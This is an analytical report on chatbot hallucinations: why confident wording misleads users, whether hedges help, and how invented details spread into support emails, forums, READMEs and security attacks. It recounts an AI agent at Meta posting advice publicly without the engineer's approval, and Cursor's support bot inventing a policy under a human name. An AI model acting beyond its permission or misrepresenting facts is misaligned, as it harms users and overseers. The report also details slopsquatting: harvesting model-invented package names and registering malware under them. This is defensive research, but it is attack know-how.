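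People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, at a rate about seven percentage points below the rate with no explanation. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations worked well, since people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with the two-sided one.

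Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other type, although they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of all answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this does not prove that a feeling of understanding caused their mistakes.

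These explanations also gave readers more to check than most of what a chatbot writes about a setting. A physics derivation contains steps that a reader with some schooling can inspect. But an explanation of "check_userpass" might say that the setting compares the password with the username, which is sensible and contains no error the reader could spot.

### Why do models sound so sure?

The best-known proposal is that models learn overconfident wording from the preferences of the people who rate their answers. In one common form of post-training, raters compare possible answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that raters choose. If raters prefer answers that sound certain, the model will learn to sound certain even when it has little basis for it.

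The research above supports this only indirectly. Rathi and colleagues attribute the idea to a 2023 paper by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, which they say posits it. It fits with the students who preferred overconfident financial advisers, but those students were choosing between people, not grading chatbot answers. A direct test would give raters pairs of answers that differ only in their hedges, train one model on those choices and another on choices that ignore wording, and compare how the two models write. Palod and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which they call speculation, that models learn to write explanations that satisfy users.

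Training text is another possible cause. The 2023 paper pointed to question-and-answer forums, where questions often sound certain and answers contain hedges. A model that imitates such text could learn to use confident phrases in the wrong places.

The study across languages supports the idea that models' confident wording partly imitates human usage. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions in each language and prompted it to include an expression of confidence. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Its accuracy varied much less, from about 81% in English to 76% in Mandarin, the language in which it expressed the most certainty. These differences in wording broadly follow how people use hedges in each language. However, the example phrases in the prompts also came from speakers of each language, which may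 account for some of the effect.

If a model's wording comes mostly from imitation, readers can learn little from it about whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or not, and between 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong. All three models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current systems.

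The test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise is a related cause, because it rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". But their argument is about whether a model answers at all. A model could guess and add "I'm not certain of this name", and under most scoring schemes the extra words wouldn't change its score.

### What people do in real conversations

Experiments tell participants to evaluate an answer, which ordinary users may never do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how users replied to chatbots in 489,283 pairs of answers and replies. The pairs came from two collections of English conversations from 2023 to 2025, one that users had shared publicly and one that they had agreed to give to researchers. The conversations were with several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

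In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a verifiable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin sorted these replies into three types. A user who asks "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" is checking. One who says the answer is wrong or offers a correction is challenging. All other replies count as accepting, even if the user never says they agree. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

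Answers often referred to outside support without supplying it. References to research, experts, reports or another authority appeared in 31.9% of answers, and web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The program that searched for these references also counted some irrelevant phrases. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 21% and the ratio to about 16 to 1.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing as "expert mimicry". In an invented example, an AI giving technical help writes "According to Apple's documentation" without a link. The phrase makes the answer sound as if someone had already checked it, but the reader has to find the right page and may never learn that it says something else.

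Users probably saw more links than were recorded, because the records do not preserve everything that appeared on the screen. Even for Perplexity, a search service, only 0.5% of recorded answers contained web addresses. About 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no source in the record, though some of the missing sources may have been visible to users.

The 28.7% is not a detection rate either, because Biswas and Lin did not measure which answers were wrong. A user who challenged an answer may have been mistaken. Users may also have checked many "accepted" answers elsewhere, since the records do not show searches in another window. The study also leaves out answers that received no reply. This matters especially for technical help, because someone who gets a command, leaves the chat and runs it will not appear in the data, whether or not the command worked.

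A language model, Qwen3-30B, labelled the replies. One person then reviewed 200 replies it had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the overall rate of visible scrutiny is an estimate and could be too low.

### After a discovered error

The witness experiments suggest that one visible mistake should make people more careful with a confident source. In the first experiment of the weight-guessing study, after the first five photographs, every adviser gave correct advice on five more without stating any confidence, and participants received no feedback. People whose adviser had been wrong earlier still discounted the advice, and so rejected some correct help.

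Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar response to machines, called algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system make errors may ignore its accurate recommendations or stop using it. This protects them from the next made-up setting, but they also lose the system's help with real ones.

The reaction is weaker in real conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, users who had checked or challenged one qualifying answer were between 2.9 percentage points less likely and 7.6 points more likely to check or challenge the next, depending on the method and the length of the conversation. Without that restriction, they were 25.5 points more likely to do so, but some users and some conversations involve more questioning throughout.

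So disputing one answer makes a user at most slightly more likely to dispute the next. This is an imperfect test of how finding an error affects trust, because users may dispute correct answers, and those who lost all trust may have closed the chat. Still, the result is consistent with the survey by Ryser and colleagues, in which about half of users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust.

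Users may also keep trusting a chatbot after catching a mistake because it covers so many subjects. A user who notices that it invented a router menu could reasonably conclude that it is bad at routers and still trust it about passwords. A human witness testifies about one event, so one mistake more easily casts doubt on the rest of the testimony.

### Would more hedging solve the problem?

Confident wording can cause too much trust, and people do respond to hedges, but a hedge is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to everything, people can't use the hedge to tell which answers to doubt. The general warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues had the same limitation, though it raised detection slightly.

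To estimate the effect of matching hedges to the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment. They kept only the responses where "I am not sure" appeared with low probabilities and "I am sure" with high ones. For these responses, people's confidence matched accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not test a chatbot that chose its wording this way.

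The participants' own answers did not improve, however, probably because they had nothing better to rely on. If a model is only 40% likely to be right about a question with four options, a reader who knows nothing about the subject still does better by following it than by guessing, which has a 25% chance of being right. Participants followed the model in 82% of their responses across the multiple-choice experiments. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

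A person with a technical problem has more options than the experiment allowed, such as opening the manual, asking someone else or leaving the setting alone. A hedge could help by prompting one of these, especially where following a bad instruction could do more harm than doing nothing.

Current models would also have to hedge in the right places, and by default most do so poorly. Tao and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions and converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. On the scale Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, GPT-5 mini's wording scored 0.54 and 0.57 on two question sets. Prompting it to hedge if unsure raised those scores to 0.60 and 0.67, and raised its score on a third, harder set from 0.76 to 0.81. Extra training also improved a smaller model's hedging, so the problem seems at least partly fixable,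 and models released since then may do better.

Even a well-placed hedge has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the developer. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 scores from people who rated how confident model-written sentences sounded. Only about a quarter fell within the range the researchers accepted, which was one standard deviation either side of the average among the most careful raters. Some raters had ignored the instructions, but others may have read the phrases differently. The Japanese results also suggest a risk that people will pay less attention to hedges as hedges become more common.

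In the conversation records on technical help, hedged answers had an 8% higher ratio of checking to accepting than unhedged ones, and a 14% lower ratio of challenging to accepting. Suppose that for every 1,000 unhedged answers users accept, they check 100 and challenge 200 (invented figures). For every 1,000 hedged answers they accept, they would check about 108 and challenge about 172, so the total checked or challenged would fall from 300 to about 280. These are associations, and chatbots may hedge on different kinds of questions.

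Biswas and Lin suggest that uncertain wording may prompt users to ask a diagnostic question during troubleshooting. A user who reads "this setting may have a different name on your system" might reply, "Which name does mine use?" The question is sensible, but the user is asking the same model that gave the uncertain answer.

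## How do invented answers spread through support desks, forums and documentation?

A false technical detail becomes harder to recognise once someone copies it out of a chatbot. Suppose an administrator asks a chatbot how to keep usernames out of passwords, gets the invented setting "check_userpass", and pastes it into a reply on a Linux forum without mentioning the chatbot. Another administrator finds the reply and copies the line into her company's setup guide. A new colleague reading the guide has more reason to trust the line than the first administrator had, because it now comes from the company's own instructions, even though nobody has checked it.

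That example is made up. Many of its steps are documented in real cases, but none of the cases below follows a single answer through all of them.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Documented |
| A person or program passes it on | Documented at a support desk, on a workplace forum and in emails |
| The "AI" label disappears | Documented in some cases; in another, the label stayed and someone followed the advice anyway |
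| Readers trust the answer because they trust the channel | Mostly inferred from what readers did |
| Other people act on it or copy it | Action is documented; where copied text came from is often uncertain |
| The text returns through search engines or training data | Inferred |

### When the support desk gives the answer

In April 2025, Cursor, a program that helps people write code, began logging some users out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support about it and got an email signed "Sam", which said the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was an AI support bot and that the policy did not exist.

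The false claim came from the company's own support desk, which is normally a good place to check claims about its product. A test would also have failed to expose it, because a user who logged in on a second device might well have lost access on the first. The company later said it was investigating a bug that logged users out, and to a user this bug would have looked the same as enforcement of the policy.

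Cursor's customers are mostly programmers, but none of them were experts on the company's login rules. They also could not easily tell who was writing to them, since the bot used a human name. Another customer, the co-founder of a healthcare company, told Goldman that support had sent her the same reply several times about a different fault, and that she thought AI had "likely" written it.

The user described the email on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Others then spread the false policy by complaining about it. They probably had little reason to doubt it, because companies do introduce unpopular rules. The size of the damage is unclear, because Goldman writes of a "wave of cancellations" but gives no number, while eWeek reports that some users threatened to cancel.

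The publicity also led to a correction. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". If the user had believed the email and cancelled, the company might not have noticed the mistake. Cursor later began labelling its AI support replies. By the time of eWeek's report, someone had deleted the Reddit post that quoted the email, so people who had read it and left may never have seen the correction.

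*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, deals with who pays when a customer relies on such an answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt booked two flights for a total of $1,630.36 and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the trip.

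The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, but Moffatt acted on the wrong answer in the reply itself. Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee, who gave a rough figure for the discounted fare. There was no evidence that they had discussed whether a customer could claim the discount later.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that the customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He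 awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without supplying their text. Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a company and its customer, so his reasoning applies most directly to a company's own chatbot. It applies much less clearly to a general chatbot that invents a feature of someone else's product.

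The case may not involve a language model. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone may have written the misleading text by hand. Yet PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an overview of companies' liability, presents the case under a heading about AI hallucinations. It also reports that Air Canada called the chatbot responsible for its own statements. That description comes from Rivers, who noted in the ruling that the airline had not explained its argument and then summarized what it amounted to.

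PYMNTS points out that customers see an invented policy in the same place as the company's real ones, so it carries the same authority. Rivers took a similar view when he found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. His finding is the best support for the idea that people trust an answer because of the channel it comes through, but it is a legal judgment about one customer. An experiment to test the idea would have to show people the same false answer from a support desk and from a general chatbot, and count how many followed it in each case.

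### A labelled answer on a workplace forum

In March 2026, an AI's answer on an internal forum at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, led to a serious security incident even though it carried a label. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. Together with The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), its account gives the following sequence:

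1. An employee posted a technical question on the forum.
2. A software engineer asked an AI agent to analyse the question. (An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can take actions such as posting a message.)
3. The agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see it.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate.
5. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data that they had no permission to view.

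Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

The third step removed a possible check. If the agent had shown the answer only to the engineer, the engineer could have tested it, corrected it or decided not to post it. The engineer could also have missed the error, so this might not have prevented the incident. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to share the answer.

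A missing label cannot explain what happened. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that a note at the foot of the answer identified it as automated, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. Like the general warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a label of this kind covers the whole answer and does not help a reader find the wrong part. It may still have made other people more cautious, but one incident cannot show how many read the label and decided against the advice.

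Clayton also argued that the agent only gave a wrong answer, which a human could also have done. The Verge replied that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. Both points are reasonable, and there are no figures to decide between them. It would help to know how often advice from human colleagues on the same forum causes similar incidents.

According to Clayton, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Knowing better is not much of a safeguard, because people usually ask for help with things they don't know. Other checks are more useful, but they depend on whether the engineer could safely test the change before making it on a live system.

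These reports call the advice inaccurate but don't describe it, so none of them shows that it contained a fabrication. Following the advice changed who could see the data, so at least one step must have worked. An invented command would probably have failed with an error, so the harmful part may well have been a real instruction in the wrong place.

Later accounts treated this uncertainty as more settled. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes the incident as partly an "AI hallucination". OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had only compared its own tool to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It also says AI systems acted without authorisation and caused a breach, which could lead readers to think the agent changed the access settings itself.

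The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, labels the text of this entry as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The mistakes may come from the article the entry summarises rather than the model. Readers who see the entry on an OECD website still have some reason to trust it, and anyone quoting it elsewhere can easily leave out the label.

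### Sites that depend on volunteers

Many people can see a wrong answer on a public forum and object to it, which isn't true of a private email. This defence requires enough knowledgeable readers for the number of answers. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had too few such readers for the number of answers, and in December 2022 it banned answers written by ChatGPT, at first temporarily.

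The site's moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but usually looked good, and that people were posting them without the knowledge or willingness to check. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer closely to find its errors, and with thousands of these answers, the volunteers who look after the site could not keep up. The site later extended the rule to text from other generative AI tools, including answers that a person had written and a model had reworded.

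The volunteers had trouble because a chatbot's answer can take much longer to check than to post. In a hypothetical case where someone needs three minutes to copy a question into a chatbot and post the reply, and a volunteer needs 15 minutes to check it, one hour of posting produces 20 answers that take five hours to check. Volunteers have to check the correct answers too, because they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong.

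Several readers should catch more errors than one. In the early test with Stack Overflow questions described above, participants overlooked the errors in 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. If five readers each had a 39% chance of missing an error, and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it about 0.9% of the time (0.39^5).

Readers do not judge answers fully independently of one another. An invented name that follows the usual naming pattern will mislead many of them for the same reason, and a reader who sees that an answer already has several votes may check it less carefully. A question about a popular program may attract hundreds of people, including some who know the answer, while a question about an obscure router may attract only three people, all with the same problem. If models also make more mistakes on obscure subjects, errors will be most common where the fewest people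 can correct them.

Replies from people who try the advice help most when bad advice fails visibly. If an answer contains an invented install command, the first few readers who run it will get an error message and can report it. But the invented setting "check_userpass" fails silently, and the real username check is on by default. Ten administrators could add the line, see that the system rejects passwords containing a username, and thank the person who posted it. Their sincere thanks would make the false setting look well tested.

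Speed also matters, because a correction only helps people who see it before they act. At Meta, the exposure lasted less than two hours. On a public site, a wrong answer may stay up for months before an expert notices it, and people who have already used it have little reason to return to the page.

Moderators who remove suspected AI answers based on style will sometimes remove good human ones. In 2023, Stack Overflow's owner told moderators to stop deleting answers and suspending users just because they suspected AI, since it believed they were punishing too many people who had written their own answers. Many moderators objected that they could no longer enforce the site's ban on AI answers, and went on strike from June to August. Moderators could judge answers by accuracy instead, but that requires the slow checking that the ban was meant to avoid.

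### From a chatbot into published instructions

An invented detail can last longer in documentation than in a forum thread, because documentation usually has no place for readers to object. The best-known example involves Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. People ran its command-line tool for downloading models by typing "huggingface-cli", but the package that contained the tool was called "huggingface_hub". In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that language models told people to install a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist.

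Lanyado then uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The false name also appeared in the README file, or introductory page, of an Alibaba research project. People who followed that page would have installed Lanyado's package instead of the real one. His package was harmless, but someone else could have used the name to distribute malicious software, a practice called slopsquatting.

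The test shows that many downloads went to a package that should not have existed, but it does not show how many people a chatbot had misled. Automated programs also download packages, for example to scan them for malware or keep copies, and one person can download the same package many times. The name was also an easy mistake to make without AI, because someone who runs a tool by typing "huggingface-cli" might assume that the package has the same name.

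The same doubt applies to Alibaba's instructions. A researcher may have copied the install command from a chatbot, found it on another page or guessed it. All three would leave the same text in the README. Models did invent the name, and the README did contain it, but that the first led to the second is an inference.

Before the upload, the install command failed with an error because the registry had no package of that name. Afterwards, the installation succeeded, and anyone who looked up the name would have found it in the registry. Because the package was empty, a user who did not already have the real tool would probably have discovered the problem only when they tried to run it.

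### When the mistake reaches someone else

Makers of a product may hear about a false instruction only when users try to follow it. Soundslice, a website for learning music, can turn a photograph of sheet music into notation that plays on the screen. In 2025, its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations instead. The screenshots contained guitar tablature, which shows where to put the fingers, typed in ordinary characters. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could play tablature typed this way, but the site had no such feature.

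Soundslice had done nothing to cause this, but new users were disappointed in it. Unlike Cursor, it could not correct the answer at its source, because the chatbot belonged to another company. Holovaty considered adding a notice that the feature did not exist, but the company built the feature instead, so ChatGPT's instructions worked for later users.

Adding a way to import tablature was a sensible response to evident demand and fairly easy for Soundslice, but it is not a general solution. A small company can't build every feature that a chatbot invents, and a bank or an antivirus company should not change a security setting to match a false instruction. Adding the feature also made an invented detail real, so a person who looks for it now will find it and may conclude that ChatGPT was right all along.

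An AI answer can send a user to the wrong place even when every detail in it is real. In October 2026, Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, described emails from people who had lost access to their accounts and wanted his help. One came from a man in Russia who lost 13 years of photos when Instagram banned his account. Koebler suspected that AI had written the email and asked to see the conversation.

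The man had asked ChatGPT how to recover the account, and later whether he could email Meta. ChatGPT replied that this was probably impossible and eventually recommended contacting journalists. It listed several news outlets, gave Koebler's real email address and wrote a message in English, which the man sent. Koebler found out about ChatGPT's role only because he asked. This is a documented case of a model's text losing its label and arriving as a personal letter from a user.

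The address was real and journalists do sometimes investigate companies, so this was bad advice rather than a fabrication. It could still do harm, because a user who waits for a reporter to reply may give up on better options. Koebler argues that people turn to ChatGPT because large platforms make it almost impossible to reach a human. These users have no support desk where they can check the chatbot's advice.

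Koebler and his colleagues began asking these people how they had found the site, and everyone who answered named an AI chatbot. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice* reports that the site had received dozens of such requests in recent months, including one from a person whose iPhone was stuck in SOS mode, which allows only emergency calls. The problem recurs, but we can't tell from these requests how common it is, because journalists hear only from the people chatbots send to them. If a chatbot suggested contacting journalists in one of every 10,000 conversations about locked accounts, a million conversations would still produce 100 such suggestions.

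The reporter at Tom's Guide tried three problems: a locked Instagram account, a phone in SOS mode and a forgotten Apple password. ChatGPT gave ordinary troubleshooting advice each time and never mentioned a journalist. She suggested that OpenAI might already have fixed the problem, but three attempts are too few to tell. Even if one in ten such conversations ended with a referral to the press, there would be a 73% chance (0.9^3) of seeing none in three tries. The man in Russia had also already been through Instagram's appeals, and ChatGPT suggested journalists only after several exchanges, so a first question about a locked account might not produce the same suggestion.

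Volunteers, journalists and product makers spend time on mistakes they did not make. Koebler's team had to write back to people to find out what had happened, and Soundslice had to write new software. The chatbot's developers may not hear about this unless users report it or the case reaches the news.

### How the text could come back

Once a false detail is on a public page, it can reach new users through a chatbot that finds the page in a web search or through a later model trained on the page. Both routes are plausible because chatbots already draw on old pages, such as the 2011 support content that Google's AI linked to in Oakley's test.

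None of the cases above shows the whole loop, in which a model invents a detail, a person copies it onto a public page, and another model learns or retrieves it from there. The false names that all five of Churilov's models shared are consistent with such a loop, but there are other possible explanations, including mistakes that human authors made first.

Copies can also make a false detail look better supported than it is. If a forum reply, a company guide and a blog post all copy "check_userpass" from one chatbot answer, a careful reader may count them as three independent sources. A chatbot that searches the web could make the same mistake and cite those pages as evidence.

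Corrections are published too. A search for Cursor's one-device policy should now find news reports that it was false, and a model trained on those reports could learn that as well. But such cases are unusual, because someone has to catch the error and other people have to write about it. An invented setting in a little-read forum thread gets no news coverage, and if it fails silently, there may not even be a reply saying that it doesn't work.

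## When does an invented detail become a security risk?

An invented package name becomes dangerous when someone registers it, as happened with "huggingface-cli". The install command, which used to fail, then downloads whatever the new owner uploaded, and that code can run on the user's computer. The user also no longer sees the error message, which for many non-experts was the only sign that the name was false.

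If a package exists under the wrong name, installing it produces no error, even if its owner means no harm. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "pip install tabula" to someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The command installs an unrelated program for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in 2012. The PDF tool is called "tabula-py". The user sees a successful installation and may then spend an hour wondering why the code fails.

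*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on the user's own computer. A program that judges packages by their registry records flagged 179 of the 823 package names that the models gave. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, so a user who tried to install one would have received a package instead of an error. Few of these packages are likely to be attacks. For example, the program flagged "taskgraph", which belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

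### How slopsquatting works

According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for registering package names that models tend to invent. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names.

As Churilov describes the attack, the attacker asks models ordinary programming questions, collects the package names they invent and uploads a harmful package under each one. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, gets one of the names and installs the package. The attacker does not need to contact the victims or break into anything. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Collecting names is also cheap, since Churilov estimates that generating his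 roughly 200,000 answers cost about $1,160.

An attacker can do little with a name that a model invents only once. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated questions that had produced false names, 43% of the names came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back, according to Root.cz. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question. If a false name appears in one of every five answers, about 2,000 people will see it, and an attacker who asks ten times has an 89% chance of finding it. If the name appears in one of every 10,000 answers, about one person will see it, and the attacker's chance is 0.1%.

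Names that several models invent are even more useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach users of all of them. However, attackers can't register some of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Four begin with "@ember/", a prefix under which only the Ember project can publish packages. PyPI also blocks some names. Its security team told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on his earlier, longer list were open to registration, and Socket, a security company, found that 12 of the 18 npm names were open.

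The risk extends beyond packages and beyond people who type commands themselves. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) reports that coding agents can fetch repositories, or online folders of code, under names that a model invented.

### Do people register the invented names?

Churilov was able to study whether publishing invented names attracts attackers because he published some by accident. On 29 April 2026, he privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, he mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. If publication attracts attackers, people should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones.

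He preregistered the comparison, which means he fixed the method before checking any of the names. This keeps a researcher from trying several methods and reporting the most interesting result. The plan was in a private repository, so readers have to take his word for its date.

The published names were unusual because all five models had invented them. To keep the test fair, Churilov compared them with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented.

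| Group of names | Registered by 7 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Main comparison, published | 0 of 87 |
| Main comparison, unpublished | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All published names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) |
| All unpublished names | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. Publishing the names had no detectable effect on registration. In the main comparison, the registration rate for published names was 2.0 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher (p = 0.50).

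But the study was too small to reliably detect anything except a large effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if publication had raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The upper limit of 2.5 points also depends on just two registrations in the unpublished group. Without them, the same method would have given a limit of about 4.2 points. And few attackers may have seen the list, since people downloaded an archived copy only 20 times. The result is therefore weak evidence that publishing such a list widely is safe.

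The study also can't show whether models cause registrations, because it compared invented names only with other invented names. PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, and programmers sometimes choose an obvious name without help from a model. To find out whether 1.1% is unusually high, someone would have to measure how often people register equally plausible names that no model suggests.

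### Why a registration does not prove an attack

One of the 25 registered names carried malware, and npm replaced that package with a placeholder. Two others led to empty packages. The publisher of one said it was there to reserve the name, and the other was the only registered name from the published list. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, so anywhere from 1 to 23 of the packages could be harmful.

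Some people register invented names to protect others, or to measure how many people would install them, as Lanyado did with "huggingface-cli". A model apparently created another such name, "react-codeshift", by combining the names of two real tools, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that 237 GitHub repositories mentioned "react-codeshift". The name had spread through "skill files", instructions for AI agents that people copied, adapted and translated without checking the name.

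A researcher at the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift" to keep attackers from using it, and the package still received downloads, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). An attack would look the same to anyone who saw only the registry record, since both would appear as a new package under an invented name.

A harmless package doesn't prove good intentions either, because its owner can change it later. The fake spellcheckers in The Hacker News article contained hidden code for taking control of a computer, but the first three versions didn't run it. A later version ran the code as soon as a program loaded the spellchecker.

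### Names that once carried malware

At least 23 of the package names that the five models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed. Thirteen were on npm and ten on PyPI. These names are not among the 2,282 invented ones because people had already published packages under them.

Churilov calls the 13 npm and ten PyPI package names natural targets for slopsquatting, since the models still suggest them. That seems too strong for the npm names, because npm now holds them with placeholders, and Socket judged another such placeholder impossible to exploit. The study does not establish whether someone could register the PyPI names again.

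This history also does not show that the original attackers took the names from a model. They may have chosen names that programmers would guess or mistype, and a model is likely to produce those names too.

### Invented web addresses

A person who asks a chatbot where to log in to their bank faces a similar risk, because the chatbot may invent the address. An invented address normally leads to an error page. But anyone can register an unclaimed domain, the main part of a web address, such as "example.com". A criminal who registers the invented one can use it to host a copy of the bank's login page that steals passwords, a scam known as phishing.

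*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were simple, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

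Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. If 99 users got the same correct domain and one got a wrong one, half the listed domains would be wrong, but only 1% of users would have a wrong answer. Smaller banks fared worse than global ones in the test, which fits the idea that models make more mistakes about things that appear less often in their training text.

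A much larger study, Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, used 685,339 questions about 913 brands. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, as Netcraft does. Two small models from 2025 produced 2.1 million different addresses, and about 37% of them led nowhere. Security systems flagged another 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious. The researchers designed the questions to bring out false addresses, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

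Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim, but this figure may be far too high. In its own breakdown, only about 87,000 of the false addresses had an unregistered domain. The others added an invented page or section to a domain that somebody already owned.

The study's strongest evidence is a series of domains that criminals registered after the models had invented them. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, someone registered that domain and used it to host a copy of the marketplace that collected card details. In another case, someone registered a domain 51 days after a model invented it and used it to offer a harmful Android app.

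These cases show that models and criminals can produce the same name, but not that the criminals got it from a model. The attacker in the March case used an AI assistant to build the fake site, but the name may have come from elsewhere. In another case, the criminal registered a false bank domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Criminals have long combined a company's name with words like "login" or "business", and a model may follow the same pattern.

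Chance could also explain some matches. If criminals registered one in every 10,000 names on a watchlist of 87,000, there would be about nine matches. Unit 42 doesn't compare its list with similar names that the models never produced, or trace any victim to a chatbot's answer. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated summary, nevertheless says that the practice has led to stolen login details.

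### Wrong support numbers

A wrong telephone number may already belong to someone. Gemini gave a user seeking help with the payment app PayBox the WhatsApp number of Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel. He did not work for PayBox, and the company had no WhatsApp support, according to OKDIARIO's *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*, which relays a 2026 investigation by MIT Technology Review.

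This kind of mistake can recur. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) describes a Spanish engineer who, over three months, received at least eight calls or messages meant for pharmacies and shops. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a 2025 case in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave a user in Britain a private person's number as the contact for a train company.

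Most people who get a call because an AI invented a phone number will probably tell the caller it is a wrong number, whereas a fake login page gives no clear sign of the error. Criminals also can't easily exploit invented phone numbers, because getting a particular number is much harder than registering a chosen domain. But the caller may leave a message with an account number or a medical question before learning of the mistake, and the owner of the number has to deal with the calls.

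### When someone plants the false detail

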